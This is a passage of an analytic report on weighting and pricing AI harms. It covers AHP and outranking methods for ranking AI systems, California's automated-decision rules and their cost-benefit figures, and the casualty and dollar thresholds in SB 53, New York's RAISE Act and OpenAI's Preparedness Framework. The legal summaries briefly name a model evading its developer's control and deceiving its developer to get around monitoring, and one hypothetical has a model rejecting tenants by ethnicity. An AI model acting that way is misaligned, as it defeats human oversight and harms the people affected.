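The same mistake is easy to make with AI harm lists. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes a taxonomy with ten kinds of economic and corporate harm but only three of psychological and cognitive harm. If an assessor gave every kind the same weight, the economic group would count more than three times as much as the psychological one. Giving the taxonomy's 11 main categories equal weights would make the two groups count the same, but that is also a judgment about their relative importance.

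People also pay too little attention to ranges when setting weights, the mistake that would lead the city to buy the wrong software. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported an experiment in which they changed the ranges of the criteria and people barely adjusted their weights.

A third tendency is to start near equal weights and adjust too little, which can produce a splitting effect by itself. Suppose an assessor would, on reflection, give physical harm 60% of the weight and financial harm 40%, but she writes down weights halfway between those and equal shares. With two criteria, she gives physical harm 55%. If she divides financial harm into four equal parts, there are five criteria and an equal share is 20%. She then gives physical harm 40% and each financial part 15%, so financial harm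 outweighs physical harm by 60% to 40%.

The American drug weights are at least consistent with such a drift toward equal weights. Equal weights for 18 criteria would be 5.6% each, and the actual weights ranged from 2.4% for environmental damage to 8.1% for economic cost and for the risk of death from a single use. The experts therefore treated the gap between a drug that never kills and fentanyl as about 3.4 times as important as the gap between no environmental damage and the damage done by the worst drug. They may have believed this, and no data could show whether they were right because, as Broman and colleagues acknowledge, weights are a matter of judgement.

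Panels can reduce these errors by weighting criteria within each group and then comparing whole groups, as the American panel did. They can also check the implied exchange rates or repeat the exercise with a different list of criteria. Sometimes the weights hardly affect the result. The *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) rates language models for financial work. It gives its seven dimensions equal weight in the main results, on the grounds that no plausible weights would reverse the gap between the leading models and its open-weights baseline.

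### The analytic hierarchy process

Many studies of AI systems get their weights from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. An expert compares the criteria in pairs and says how many times more important one is than the other. As *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) explains, the analyst puts these ratios into a matrix *A* and solves

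*A***w** = *λ*ₘₐₓ**w**

where *λ*ₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix and **w**, once rescaled to sum to 1, contains the weights.

If an expert rates physical harm as 3 times as important as loss of privacy, loss of privacy as twice as important as financial loss, and physical harm as 6 times as important as financial loss, her answers are perfectly consistent and give weights of 67%, 22% and 11%. If she kept the first two ratings but rated physical harm and financial loss as equally important, her answers would contradict each other. The consistency ratio would rise to about 0.3, well above the usual limit of 0.1, and the analyst would ask her to reconsider. But this check can't detect whether an expert has neglected the range of a harm, because she can rate the importance of "privacy" consistently without knowing how much privacy is at stake.

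*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) used a version of AHP that lets experts give hesitant answers such as "at least medium importance". Seven experts compared the importance of five criteria: fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. Fairness got the highest weight and explainability the lowest. The same experts then scored seven language models, all now old, from 1 to 10 on each criterion. OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with a weighted score of 6.77. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 came second with 5.82, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 (5.63) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.30).

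The models' average scores ranged from 5.57 to 8.14 for robustness but only from 4.29 to 5.29 for explainability. With equal weights, robustness could change a model's total score by more than twice as much as explainability. The experts had compared the criteria in the abstract, before scoring the models, so they could not take this difference in ranges into account when they set the weights.

Aksoy and colleagues tested 11 sets of weights. Ten gave one criterion 90% or 99% of the total, and the other weighted all five equally. GPT-4o ranked first every time because it scored at or very near the top on every criterion, so changing the weights could make little difference. The result still depends on the scores, which were expert opinions and not test results. GPT-3.5 came second, so the experts may have been partly rating familiarity.

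AHP has another defect when analysts use it to score the options as well as set the weights. In *On a Short-coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies* (1983), Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of two others. Their example, recast here as a choice between AI systems, has three equally weighted criteria, and higher scores are better.

| System | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | AHP total | Total after adding a copy of Y |
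|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

AHP divides each score by the total for that criterion. On criterion 1, Y's share falls from 9 of 11 points to 9 of 20 when its copy is added. X's share on criterion 2 falls much less, from 9 of 11 to 9 of 12, so X moves ahead. A buyer who had chosen Y would switch to X merely because another vendor offered Y under a different name.

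Analysts can score options on a fixed scale so that adding a new one does not by itself reorder the others. Aksoy and colleagues scored the models on their list this way and used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) only for the weights.

### A hospital's choice of diagnostic system

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) has an example closer to a deployment decision. A hospital must choose between two hypothetical diagnostic systems. System A is more accurate because it uses a lot of patient data, while System B protects privacy better and performs more evenly across demographic groups. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best, A scores 4 for accuracy and 2 each for privacy and fairness. B scores 3 for accuracy and 4 each for privacy and fairness.

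If *w* is the weight on accuracy, A's total is 2 + 2*w* and B's is 4 − *w*, so A wins only when *w* is above two-thirds. The paper uses different weights for five clinical settings, and A wins only in the emergency department, by 3.4 to 3.3.

The two-thirds threshold depends on what a point of accuracy means. The gap between a 3 and a 4 might be one missed diagnosis in a thousand or one in ten. If the hospital gave B a 2 for accuracy, A would win at any weight on accuracy above one-half.

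The framework also treats dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy as constraints, and excludes any option that falls below a minimum on them before adding up scores. The hospital example sets no minimum. If it required a privacy score of at least 3, System A would be excluded even in the emergency department, however much weight clinicians put on accuracy.

Neither this example nor the ranking of language models led to a real deployment decision. *Decoding Beyond the Algorithm*, a master's thesis (Koster, 2024), came somewhat closer to one. Stakeholder representatives from the consultancy PwC weighted criteria for AI that detects financial fraud, and building a system in-house ranked first, but the choice between building and buying was semi-hypothetical. These applications show that the method can be used on AI systems, but they provide no evidence that it leads to better deployments.

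### Outranking

Outranking methods limit how far a good score can make up for a bad one. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) describes one option as outranking another if it does well on enough important criteria and is not significantly worse on any single one. ELECTRE, a family of such methods, makes this precise with two tests. In a simple version, the criteria on which the first option is at least as good must have a combined weight that reaches a cut-off. The first option must also trail by less than a set amount, called a veto threshold, on every other criterion.

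Suppose the hospital sets the cut-off at 0.6 and the veto at a gap of 2 points. In the emergency department, accuracy has a weight of 0.7, so System A meets the cut-off. But A trails by 2 points on both privacy and fairness, which triggers the veto. System B doesn't outrank A either, because privacy and fairness have a combined weight of only 0.3. This method therefore leaves the two systems unranked, although A won by a tenth of a point under the weighted sum. In a clinic where accuracy had a weight of 0.4, B would outrank A, because it would reach the cut-off exactly and trail by only 1 point on accuracy.

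The method leaves a pair unranked when it does not produce sufficient grounds for ranking them. A different cut-off or veto might allow a ranking, so the pair is not necessarily incomparable in the philosophical sense.

PROMETHEE, another family, measures how strongly each option beats the others and how strongly they beat it. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) notes that PROMETHEE I gives a partial ranking and PROMETHEE II a complete one. Suppose one system scores 0.50 for its wins and 0.35 for its losses, while a second scores 0.25 and 0.20. PROMETHEE I would leave them unranked because the first scores higher on both wins and losses. PROMETHEE II subtracts losses from wins and puts the first ahead, by 0.15 to 0.05. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) applies PROMETHEE II to text embedding models,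 where a complete ranking is less controversial because all the criteria measure performance. When the criteria are unlike harms, the subtraction brings back some of the compensation that outranking was supposed to limit.

Outranking has its own drawbacks. Someone has to choose the cut-off and the veto, and, as with any threshold rule, a small change in either can alter the result. The simple version of ELECTRE also ignores the size of a lead, so a tiny advantage on an important criterion counts as much as a huge one. The results can even be circular. With three equally weighted criteria, X may beat Y on two of them, Y may beat Z on two, and Z may beat X on two. If no veto applies, each system outranks the next and none is best.

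The hospital paper uses a weighted sum partly because patients and staff can follow it more easily, but suggests outranking for cases that may involve violations of dignity. An unranked result would at least keep the hospital from buying System A because it scored a tenth of a point higher. The hospital would still need a diagnostic system, so its staff would have to negotiate better privacy terms with the vendor or decide, without a score, whether the extra accuracy justified the intrusion on privacy.

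## Pricing privacy and dignity: California's rules on automated decisions

A point on a hospital's privacy scale has no meaning outside the exercise that produced it, so economists often express harms in dollars, which can be compared with ordinary costs. US regulators have used this approach, called cost–benefit analysis, for decades. If a regulator can put a dollar value on an unfair refusal, it can compare that harm directly with what a company would spend on compliance.

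The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which voters created in 2020, commissioned an economic assessment of its draft rules on automated decisions. The economists priced cybercrime in detail but put no price on unfair treatment by software.

### What the rules cover

The agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. The rules require cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, and they give people rights when software makes important decisions about them. From 1 January 2027, a business that lets software replace human judgement in granting or refusing loans, housing, education, work or healthcare must tell people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

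*CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) describes the risk assessment as a balancing test. Before starting a risky use of personal information, a business must ask whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits to them, the business, other stakeholders and the public. "Privacy" is used very broadly, and the examples of negative impacts include data breaches, discrimination, coerced consent, loss of control over one's information, and economic, physical, reputational and psychological harm.

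One of the agency's examples is an employer that films job interviews and uses emotion-recognition software to decide whom to hire. The employer would have to weigh cheaper hiring against an applicant's lost wages and her humiliation at being rejected for her facial expression, but the rules don't specify a unit for the comparison.

### What the economists priced

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the draft rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. For the benefits, they looked at seven kinds of cybercrime that audits and risk assessments might reduce, such as ransomware and identity theft. The calculation for 2027 has three steps:

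1. Californians would report losses of $2.4 billion to the FBI without the rules.
2. Only about 20% of one ransomware group's victims had reported the crime. If that rate holds for all seven crimes, the true losses are $2.4 billion ÷ 0.2 = $12 billion.
3. The rules would prevent 12.6% of these losses, or about $1.5 billion.

The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey, in which data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations that were far from complying with security laws. This is a correlation, and companies that neglect the law may also have weak security for other reasons.

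The forecast for 2036 is harder to believe. It has reported losses growing 44-fold in nine years, to $105.2 billion, and savings reaching $66.3 billion. Behnke and colleagues calculated the past annual growth rate by dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years, and their totals are possible only if they then compounded that rate. Suppose losses rose from $100 to $800 over seven years. That is an increase of 700%, or 100% a year by their method, but compounding 100% a year for seven years turns $100 into $12,800. Their 2036 figure implies true losses of $526 billion, roughly an eighth of California's present annual output.

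The economists acknowledged that they could not quantify the vast majority of the benefits. They had no data for pricing any benefit of the automated-decision rules, so they described in words benefits such as less discrimination and more control over personal information. They also described in words the fear and anxiety that follow identity theft, though a health economist might have measured those in health units.

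The agency later updated the figures for the final rules. These are the ten-year totals in CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*:

| Part of the rules | Cost | Priced benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.44 billion | $282 billion, shared with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | Included above |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | None |
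| Updates to older privacy rules | $328 million | None |

On these figures, deleting the automated-decision rules would have increased the net benefit by $448 million. The agency did not propose that, and it stressed that the total left out many benefits. But anyone who looked only at the total would have seen every protection against unfair automated decisions as a cost with no benefit.

### How the rules narrowed

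The automated-decision rules did become much narrower between CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) and the final version.

| Subject | Draft, November 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces human decisions or "substantially facilitates" them | Makes decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Also insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries | These three removed |
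| Profiling for targeted advertising | Right to opt out | No opt-out under these rules |
| Identification or profiling from faces and bodies | Business must check accuracy and discrimination | Separate duty removed |
| Reports to the agency | Shortened versions of each risk assessment | Mostly counts and categories |

The change in which software the rules cover may matter most. The draft would probably have covered LoanLens, the fictional credit-scoring system, which gives its scores to a loan officer who makes the final decision. Under the final text, a bank using LoanLens avoids the automated-decision duties if the officer understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

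The estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of the drop came from a new assumption that businesses already follow a cybersecurity framework, not from narrowing the rules. The benefits given a dollar value rose from $186 billion to $282 billion because the agency expected savings from reduced cybercrime to keep growing. That figure had never included the benefits of protecting people from automated decisions, so protecting fewer people could not lower it.

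The public record doesn't establish that the cost estimates caused the narrowing. CPPA presents the lower costs as a result of the changes. The reason it usually gives for a change is to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and it also cites public comments and consistency with laws elsewhere. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the board voted 5–0 after heavy lobbying by technology and business groups, civil society and Governor Gavin Newsom. Cost may well have come up in that lobbying, along with the argument that the agency was exceeding its legal powers.

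### When the risks outweigh the benefits

Under section 7154 of the draft, a business "must not process" information if it finds that the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. The final version has a new title, "Goal of a Risk Assessment", and restates the aim of the underlying statute, which CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) gives as "restricting or prohibiting" such processing. The agency explained that it wanted the goal and the requirements in one place.

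A business must still record whether it will go ahead, and Francis and Gluck treat that decision as depending on the balance of risks and benefits. But because the rules state a goal rather than a ban, it is less clear what rule a business would break if it found the risks greater and went ahead anyway.

The final rules also make it harder for outsiders to check how a business weighed benefits against harms. The draft required the business to document the benefits and harms it identified. It must still identify them, but it may now leave them out of the report that the agency or the state's attorney general can demand. An official who asked about the emotion-recognition software would see its purpose, its safeguards and the decision to use it, but not necessarily the benefits and harms the employer had considered.

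The agency also dropped a requirement to estimate expected profit where possible. This may be a smaller loss than it seems, because seeing a $2 million profit next to a sentence about humiliation could lead readers to give the profit more weight simply because it is a number.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Economists have methods for pricing things that nobody sells. The usual measure is willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to avoid a harm or reduce its risk. The alternative is willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would accept for bearing the harm or risk. Researchers either ask people in surveys or infer the amounts from behaviour, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

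The best-known product of this approach is the value of a statistical life (VSL):

VSL = WTP ÷ reduction in the risk of death

Suppose a safety measure would cut each city resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and the average resident would pay $130 for it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is then $130 ÷ 0.00001 = $13 million. If the city has 100,000 residents, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. A regulator using this value would approve the measure at a cost of $8 million and reject it at $20 million. The US Department of Transportation used a similar figure, $13.2 million, for 2023.

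The value of a statistical life (VSL) adds up small payments for small changes in the risk of death. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person, or what that person would accept to die. It is still an explicit exchange rate between deaths and money, while some laws on frontier AI only imply one by setting thresholds for both.

An analyst could use the same formula for a dignitary harm. If job applicants would each pay $2 to cut their chance of an unexplained automated rejection by 1 in 1,000, preventing one such rejection would be worth $2 ÷ 0.001 = $2,000. The arithmetic works as well as it does for deaths, but the $2 figure depends heavily on how the analyst asks for it and whom they ask.

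### Two prices for the same privacy

Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. For other goods, the amount people demand is often about twice what they would pay, but here it was 16 times as high.

A gap that size can reverse a decision. A privacy rule that protects a million people and costs $200 million a year would fail a cost-benefit test if privacy were valued at $5 a month per person, because its annual benefit would be only $60 million. At $80 a month, the benefit would be $960 million and the rule would pass.

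The survey answers were hypothetical, but the gap also appears with real money. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave gift cards to shoppers at a mall. Some received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and could swap it for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both groups were choosing between anonymity and an extra $2. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

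Even the order of the options affected what shoppers chose. Among those who started with neither card and chose between the two, 42% took the anonymous card when the form listed it first, and 27% did when it was listed second.

One response is to let the law decide which measure to use. If people have a right to their privacy, a company should have to offer enough for them to give it up, so the measure is willingness to accept (WTA). If companies have a right to the data, people must buy their privacy back, so the measure is willingness to pay (WTP). California's opt-out rights suggest the first view. This is a sensible way to choose between the two questions, but it doesn't make the answers to either one stable. Winegar and Sunstein concluded that people often lack the information to value their data, and that policymakers should give little or no weight to either figure.

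### Income, numbers and refusals to trade

WTP also depends on what people can afford. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated an average VSL of $6.4 million in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones. Within the United States, regulators avoid valuing poor people's lives less than rich people's by using one average for everyone. A company that values privacy by surveying its own customers might not use a single average. It could then find that monitoring poor tenants does less harm than monitoring rich ones, simply because poor tenants can't pay as much to stop it. WTA isn't limited by what people can pay, though income still affects it.

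People's answers also often barely change with the size of the harm, a problem economists call insensitivity to scope. In a well-known study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Different groups read that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, so the implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

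If people think about privacy in the same way, a survey about a leak of 10,000 medical records would produce nearly the same total as one about a million records. An analyst could then get almost any value per record by choosing the size of the leak. The economist Richard Carson has argued that well-designed surveys usually find higher values for larger benefits. But those values may not rise in proportion to the benefits, and multiplying a price per person by the number of people works only if they come close to doing so.

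Some people refuse to name a price. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, had participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a young boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants condemned him if he chose the other needs. If he saved the boy, they thought worse of him for taking a long time to decide, but they thought better of him for taking a long time when he had to choose between the lives of two boys. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one.

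When a survey asks people to put a price on dignity, those who find the question offensive may answer zero, name an enormous sum or skip it. Analysts often discard such responses as protests. The average then leaves out many of the people who care most, and it looks more precise than it should.

Elizabeth Anderson holds that a person who refuses to put a price on her dignity understands its value correctly. Whether the refusals are a distortion depends partly on whether Anderson is right.

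### Prices set by courts and settlements

Prices could also come from court awards, which have the advantage that judges hear evidence about an actual wrong. The European Commission declined to price effects on fundamental rights for the AI Act, but in *Bindl v Commission* an EU court awarded €400 for one of the Commission's own violations.

The man in that case had used the "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission website to register for an event. The link sent his IP address to Facebook's owner, Meta, in the United States without the safeguards that EU law required. In January 2025, the court found that this had left him uncertain about what was happening to his data.

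He had asked for exactly €400. The court rejected his separate claim for €800 over how the Commission handled his request for information. The award shows that a court will compensate someone for uncertainty about his data even if he has lost no money. The amount is weak evidence of how bad the uncertainty was, since the court might also have accepted a claim for €300 or €600.

Settlements over AI are even harder to interpret as prices. In March 2025, a US judge approved a settlement with Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of online photos. Clearview had little cash, so the people in the photos received a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. Split among 100 million people, that would be about 50 cents each, before legal fees. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for using pirated books, or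 about $3,000 a book.

The amounts reflect the laws behind the claims, the number of claimants and what each company could afford, so they are not evidence that pirating a book is thousands of times as bad as adding someone's face to a surveillance database. An assessor who used them as severity scores would bring all of those factors into the assessment.

### Two federal rules on dignity

The best argument for pricing dignity despite these problems is that a harm without a price tends to count as zero, as in California's ten-year totals. A 2011 federal executive order is meant to prevent this by letting agencies consider values that are hard to quantify, including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". It doesn't specify how to weigh them against costs, and the US Department of Justice has tried two approaches.

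The first was in a 2010 rule on access for people with disabilities. Among other things, the rule required more space beside the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that wheelchair users could move across from the side without help. The costs of this requirement exceeded the benefits that the department could price, which were mainly savings of time. It had no price for safety, independence or avoiding humiliation, so it calculated how much these would have to be worth:

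break-even value = (cost − priced benefits) ÷ number of uses

| Type of room | Yearly cost minus priced benefits | Yearly uses | Break-even value per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door swings out | $32.6 million | 677 million | Just under 5 cents |
| Door swings in | $19.1 million | 8.7 million | About $2.20 |

This is called break-even analysis. The department judged that using a toilet safely and without another person's help was worth more than these amounts, and it kept the requirement. It didn't have to estimate how much more. The result for doors that swing out is very persuasive, because almost nobody would put the value below 5 cents. A sceptic could dispute the $2.20 figure, though it is still modest.

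In a 2012 rule on preventing rape in prisons, the department did set prices. It valued preventing one case of the most serious category of sexual abuse of an adult at $310,000 based on willingness to pay, or $480,000 based on the estimated compensation a victim would need. For a young person in custody, the compensation figure was $675,000. Full compliance would cost about $470 million a year, so the rule's benefits would equal its costs if it prevented about 1,500 of the most serious adult cases a year at the lower value, or about 980 at the higher one. The department estimated that more than 200,000 people had suffered some kind of sexual abuse in custody in 2008.

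The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2012) attacked this analysis in *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* for treating rape as if it were a transaction, with a price at which a victim might agree to it. The department acknowledged that its figures left out benefits such as human dignity.

The prices also added less to the analysis than they seem to. If the department had expected the rule to prevent 5,000 serious cases a year, break-even analysis would have shown that the rule was worthwhile as long as preventing each case was worth at least $94,000. Hardly anyone would dispute that preventing a case is worth that much, and nobody would have had to choose between $310,000 and $480,000. Prices would matter more if the costs and benefits were closer, but the gap between WTP and WTA would also be most likely to change the result then.

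Rachel Bayefsky (2014), in *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that agencies should describe effects on dignity in specific terms instead of pricing them. The toilet rule did this well by describing what a wheelchair user has to do in a cramped room and who has to help, which tells a reader more than the word "dignity" would. Such a description also makes break-even analysis more useful, because people need to know what an effect is to judge whether it is worth $2.20.

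### A break-even test for California

The same method works for California's automated-decision rules. They cost $448 million over ten years, or about $45 million a year if we ignore discounting. They have no priced benefits to subtract, so the break-even value depends only on the number we divide the cost by. The first row below uses the state's population, and the other two use invented numbers.

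| Who or what counts | Number a year | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| All residents of California | 39 million | $1.15 per resident |
| People facing a covered decision | 500,000 | $90 per person |
| Unfair refusals prevented | 10,000 | $4,500 per refusal |

All three rows describe the same $45 million, but the rules look cheap in the first and expensive in the third. Supporters will prefer to divide by the whole population, and opponents by the number of refusals prevented. The third row is the most informative because it concerns the harm the rules are meant to reduce. It also depends on the number that is hardest to find, because nobody can count prevented refusals.

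Break-even analysis therefore still involves guesswork, but it turns a vague disagreement about the value of dignity into two narrower ones, about how many unfair refusals the rules prevent and whether preventing one is worth $4,500. The agency expects the automated-decision rules to cover 5,233 businesses, so 10,000 refusals a year would be about two per business.

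## Severity thresholds for frontier AI: deaths, injuries and dollars

Lawmakers can act on a harm without putting a price on it by setting a threshold at which duties begin. California and New York have done this for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each state has one threshold for casualties and another for property damage, and a risk of passing either one triggers the duties. The developer OpenAI uses the same kind of rule with much higher thresholds.

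### The definitions

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

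- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a different threshold from California's SB 53. It covered "critical harms", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a rewrite that copied California's law almost word for word, as City & State (2025) reported. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The New York State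 Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the amendment's text, defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The White House estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage. That is ten times California's dollar limit and at most a tenth of OpenAI's.

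OpenAI's definition may soon change. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, most of which dates to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes how, in late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before continuing large training runs.

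### What the numbers imply

Dividing each dollar limit by the matching number of people gives an implied exchange rate.

| Threshold | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

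The last figure is $100 billion divided by 1,000 people, but OpenAI's wording allows very different rates. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion and "thousands" means 9,000, the rate is $22 million per person. With $900 billion and 2,000 people, it is $450 million.

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $13.2 million for 2023. The state laws' thresholds seem to imply a value about one and a half times as high, and OpenAI's seven or eight times as high. The real difference is larger, because the thresholds count a serious injury the same as a death. Suppose an incident kills 10 people and seriously injures 40. If each injury is a tenth as bad as a death, the incident is equivalent to 14 deaths, and setting it equal to $1 billion values each death at about $71 million.

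The MIT tracker's severity scale implied as little as $10,000 per casualty, while OpenAI's threshold implied 10,000 times as much. The two groups are unlikely to disagree that much about the value of a life, so probably neither was trying to estimate it.

New York's amendment points the same way. The implied value of a casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million when the state adopted California's wording, with no sign that legislators had changed their minds about the worth of a life. (The new number also made the law slightly broader, since an incident with 60 casualties now counts, although the amendment weakened the law in most other respects.)

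### What an "or" threshold commits its author to

A legislator can vote for SB 53 because she thinks 51 serious injuries justify its duties and so does a loss of just over $1 billion, while believing that one of these is far worse than the other. Similarly, a school may send a child home for a fever above 38°C or for vomiting twice because each is enough to justify that response, without deciding how much vomiting is as bad as one degree of fever.

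She would have to accept the $20 million rate under the stronger assumption that she cares only about severity and placed each limit exactly where a harm becomes bad enough to justify the duties. Harms just above the two limits would then be about equally severe. But lawmakers also choose limits because they are round numbers, easy to prove, or acceptable to the other side in a negotiation.

Mixed harms also show that the rule doesn't trade lives against money. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property exceeds neither limit. A rule that valued each casualty at $20 million and added everything up would put that attack at $1.7 billion, well over the dollar limit. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing does exceed the casualty limit, though most people would say the first attack is worse.

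The rule joins the two harms with "or", so anyone who accepts it accepts that either harm should trigger the same duties, and that 50 casualties without other damage should not trigger them. It also doesn't distinguish among harms above the threshold, so 51 injuries and a million deaths count the same.

Inflation will also slowly change the comparison, because the definition in SB 53 doesn't adjust for rising prices. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in twenty years will be worth about $550 million in today's money, and the implied value of a casualty will have fallen from $20 million to $11 million. Under the law, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the casualty and damage thresholds.

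### Harms that don't count

Suppose landlords across the country use a frontier model to screen tenants, and it rejects 200,000 people because of their ethnicity and sends them insulting explanations. Nobody is physically injured and no property is damaged. This harm would not count toward the threshold in SB 53, even if the model rejected two million people, because the law's definition includes no measure of humiliation, distress or discrimination.

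The money limit is also narrower than it looks. "Property" includes intangible property, but Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that a fall in the value of shares does not count. Lost wages probably don't count either, unless a court defines property broadly. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" would cover both.

Even a large number of deaths may not count, depending on how the model causes them. If 200 patients die because a hospital's model misreads their scans, the death toll is four times the threshold. But the deaths probably fall outside the definition, because the model has not helped with a weapon, evaded control or done anything that would be murder or assault if a doctor did it.

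The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. If a model contributes to sixty deaths in sixty separate conversations, no incident has more than one death. If it helps criminals steal $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the $1.5 billion total counts only if a court treats the thefts as one incident, and the law doesn't define the term. OpenAI's framework has no single-incident requirement, but under it the company closely tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be felt immediately or would be impossible to remedy. A slow harm could meet the second condition, but only if nobody could stop it in time.

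The laws' incident-reporting rules cover smaller harms. A developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These rules also have no category for an indignity or for a disadvantage to a group.

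The omission matters less if other laws cover these harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. In California, a rejected tenant could rely on anti-discrimination law. The tenant could also rely on the state's automated-decision rules if no person with real authority reviewed the decision.

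### Manipulation, removed and restored

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how a severity threshold can exclude a whole kind of harm from an assessment. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The top level of its persuasion scale was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

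The April 2025 version introduced the current definition of severe harm and five criteria for the capabilities that OpenAI tracks. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and dropped it from the tracked capabilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025) described this change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

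That is a fair description of the framework, but OpenAI continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content.

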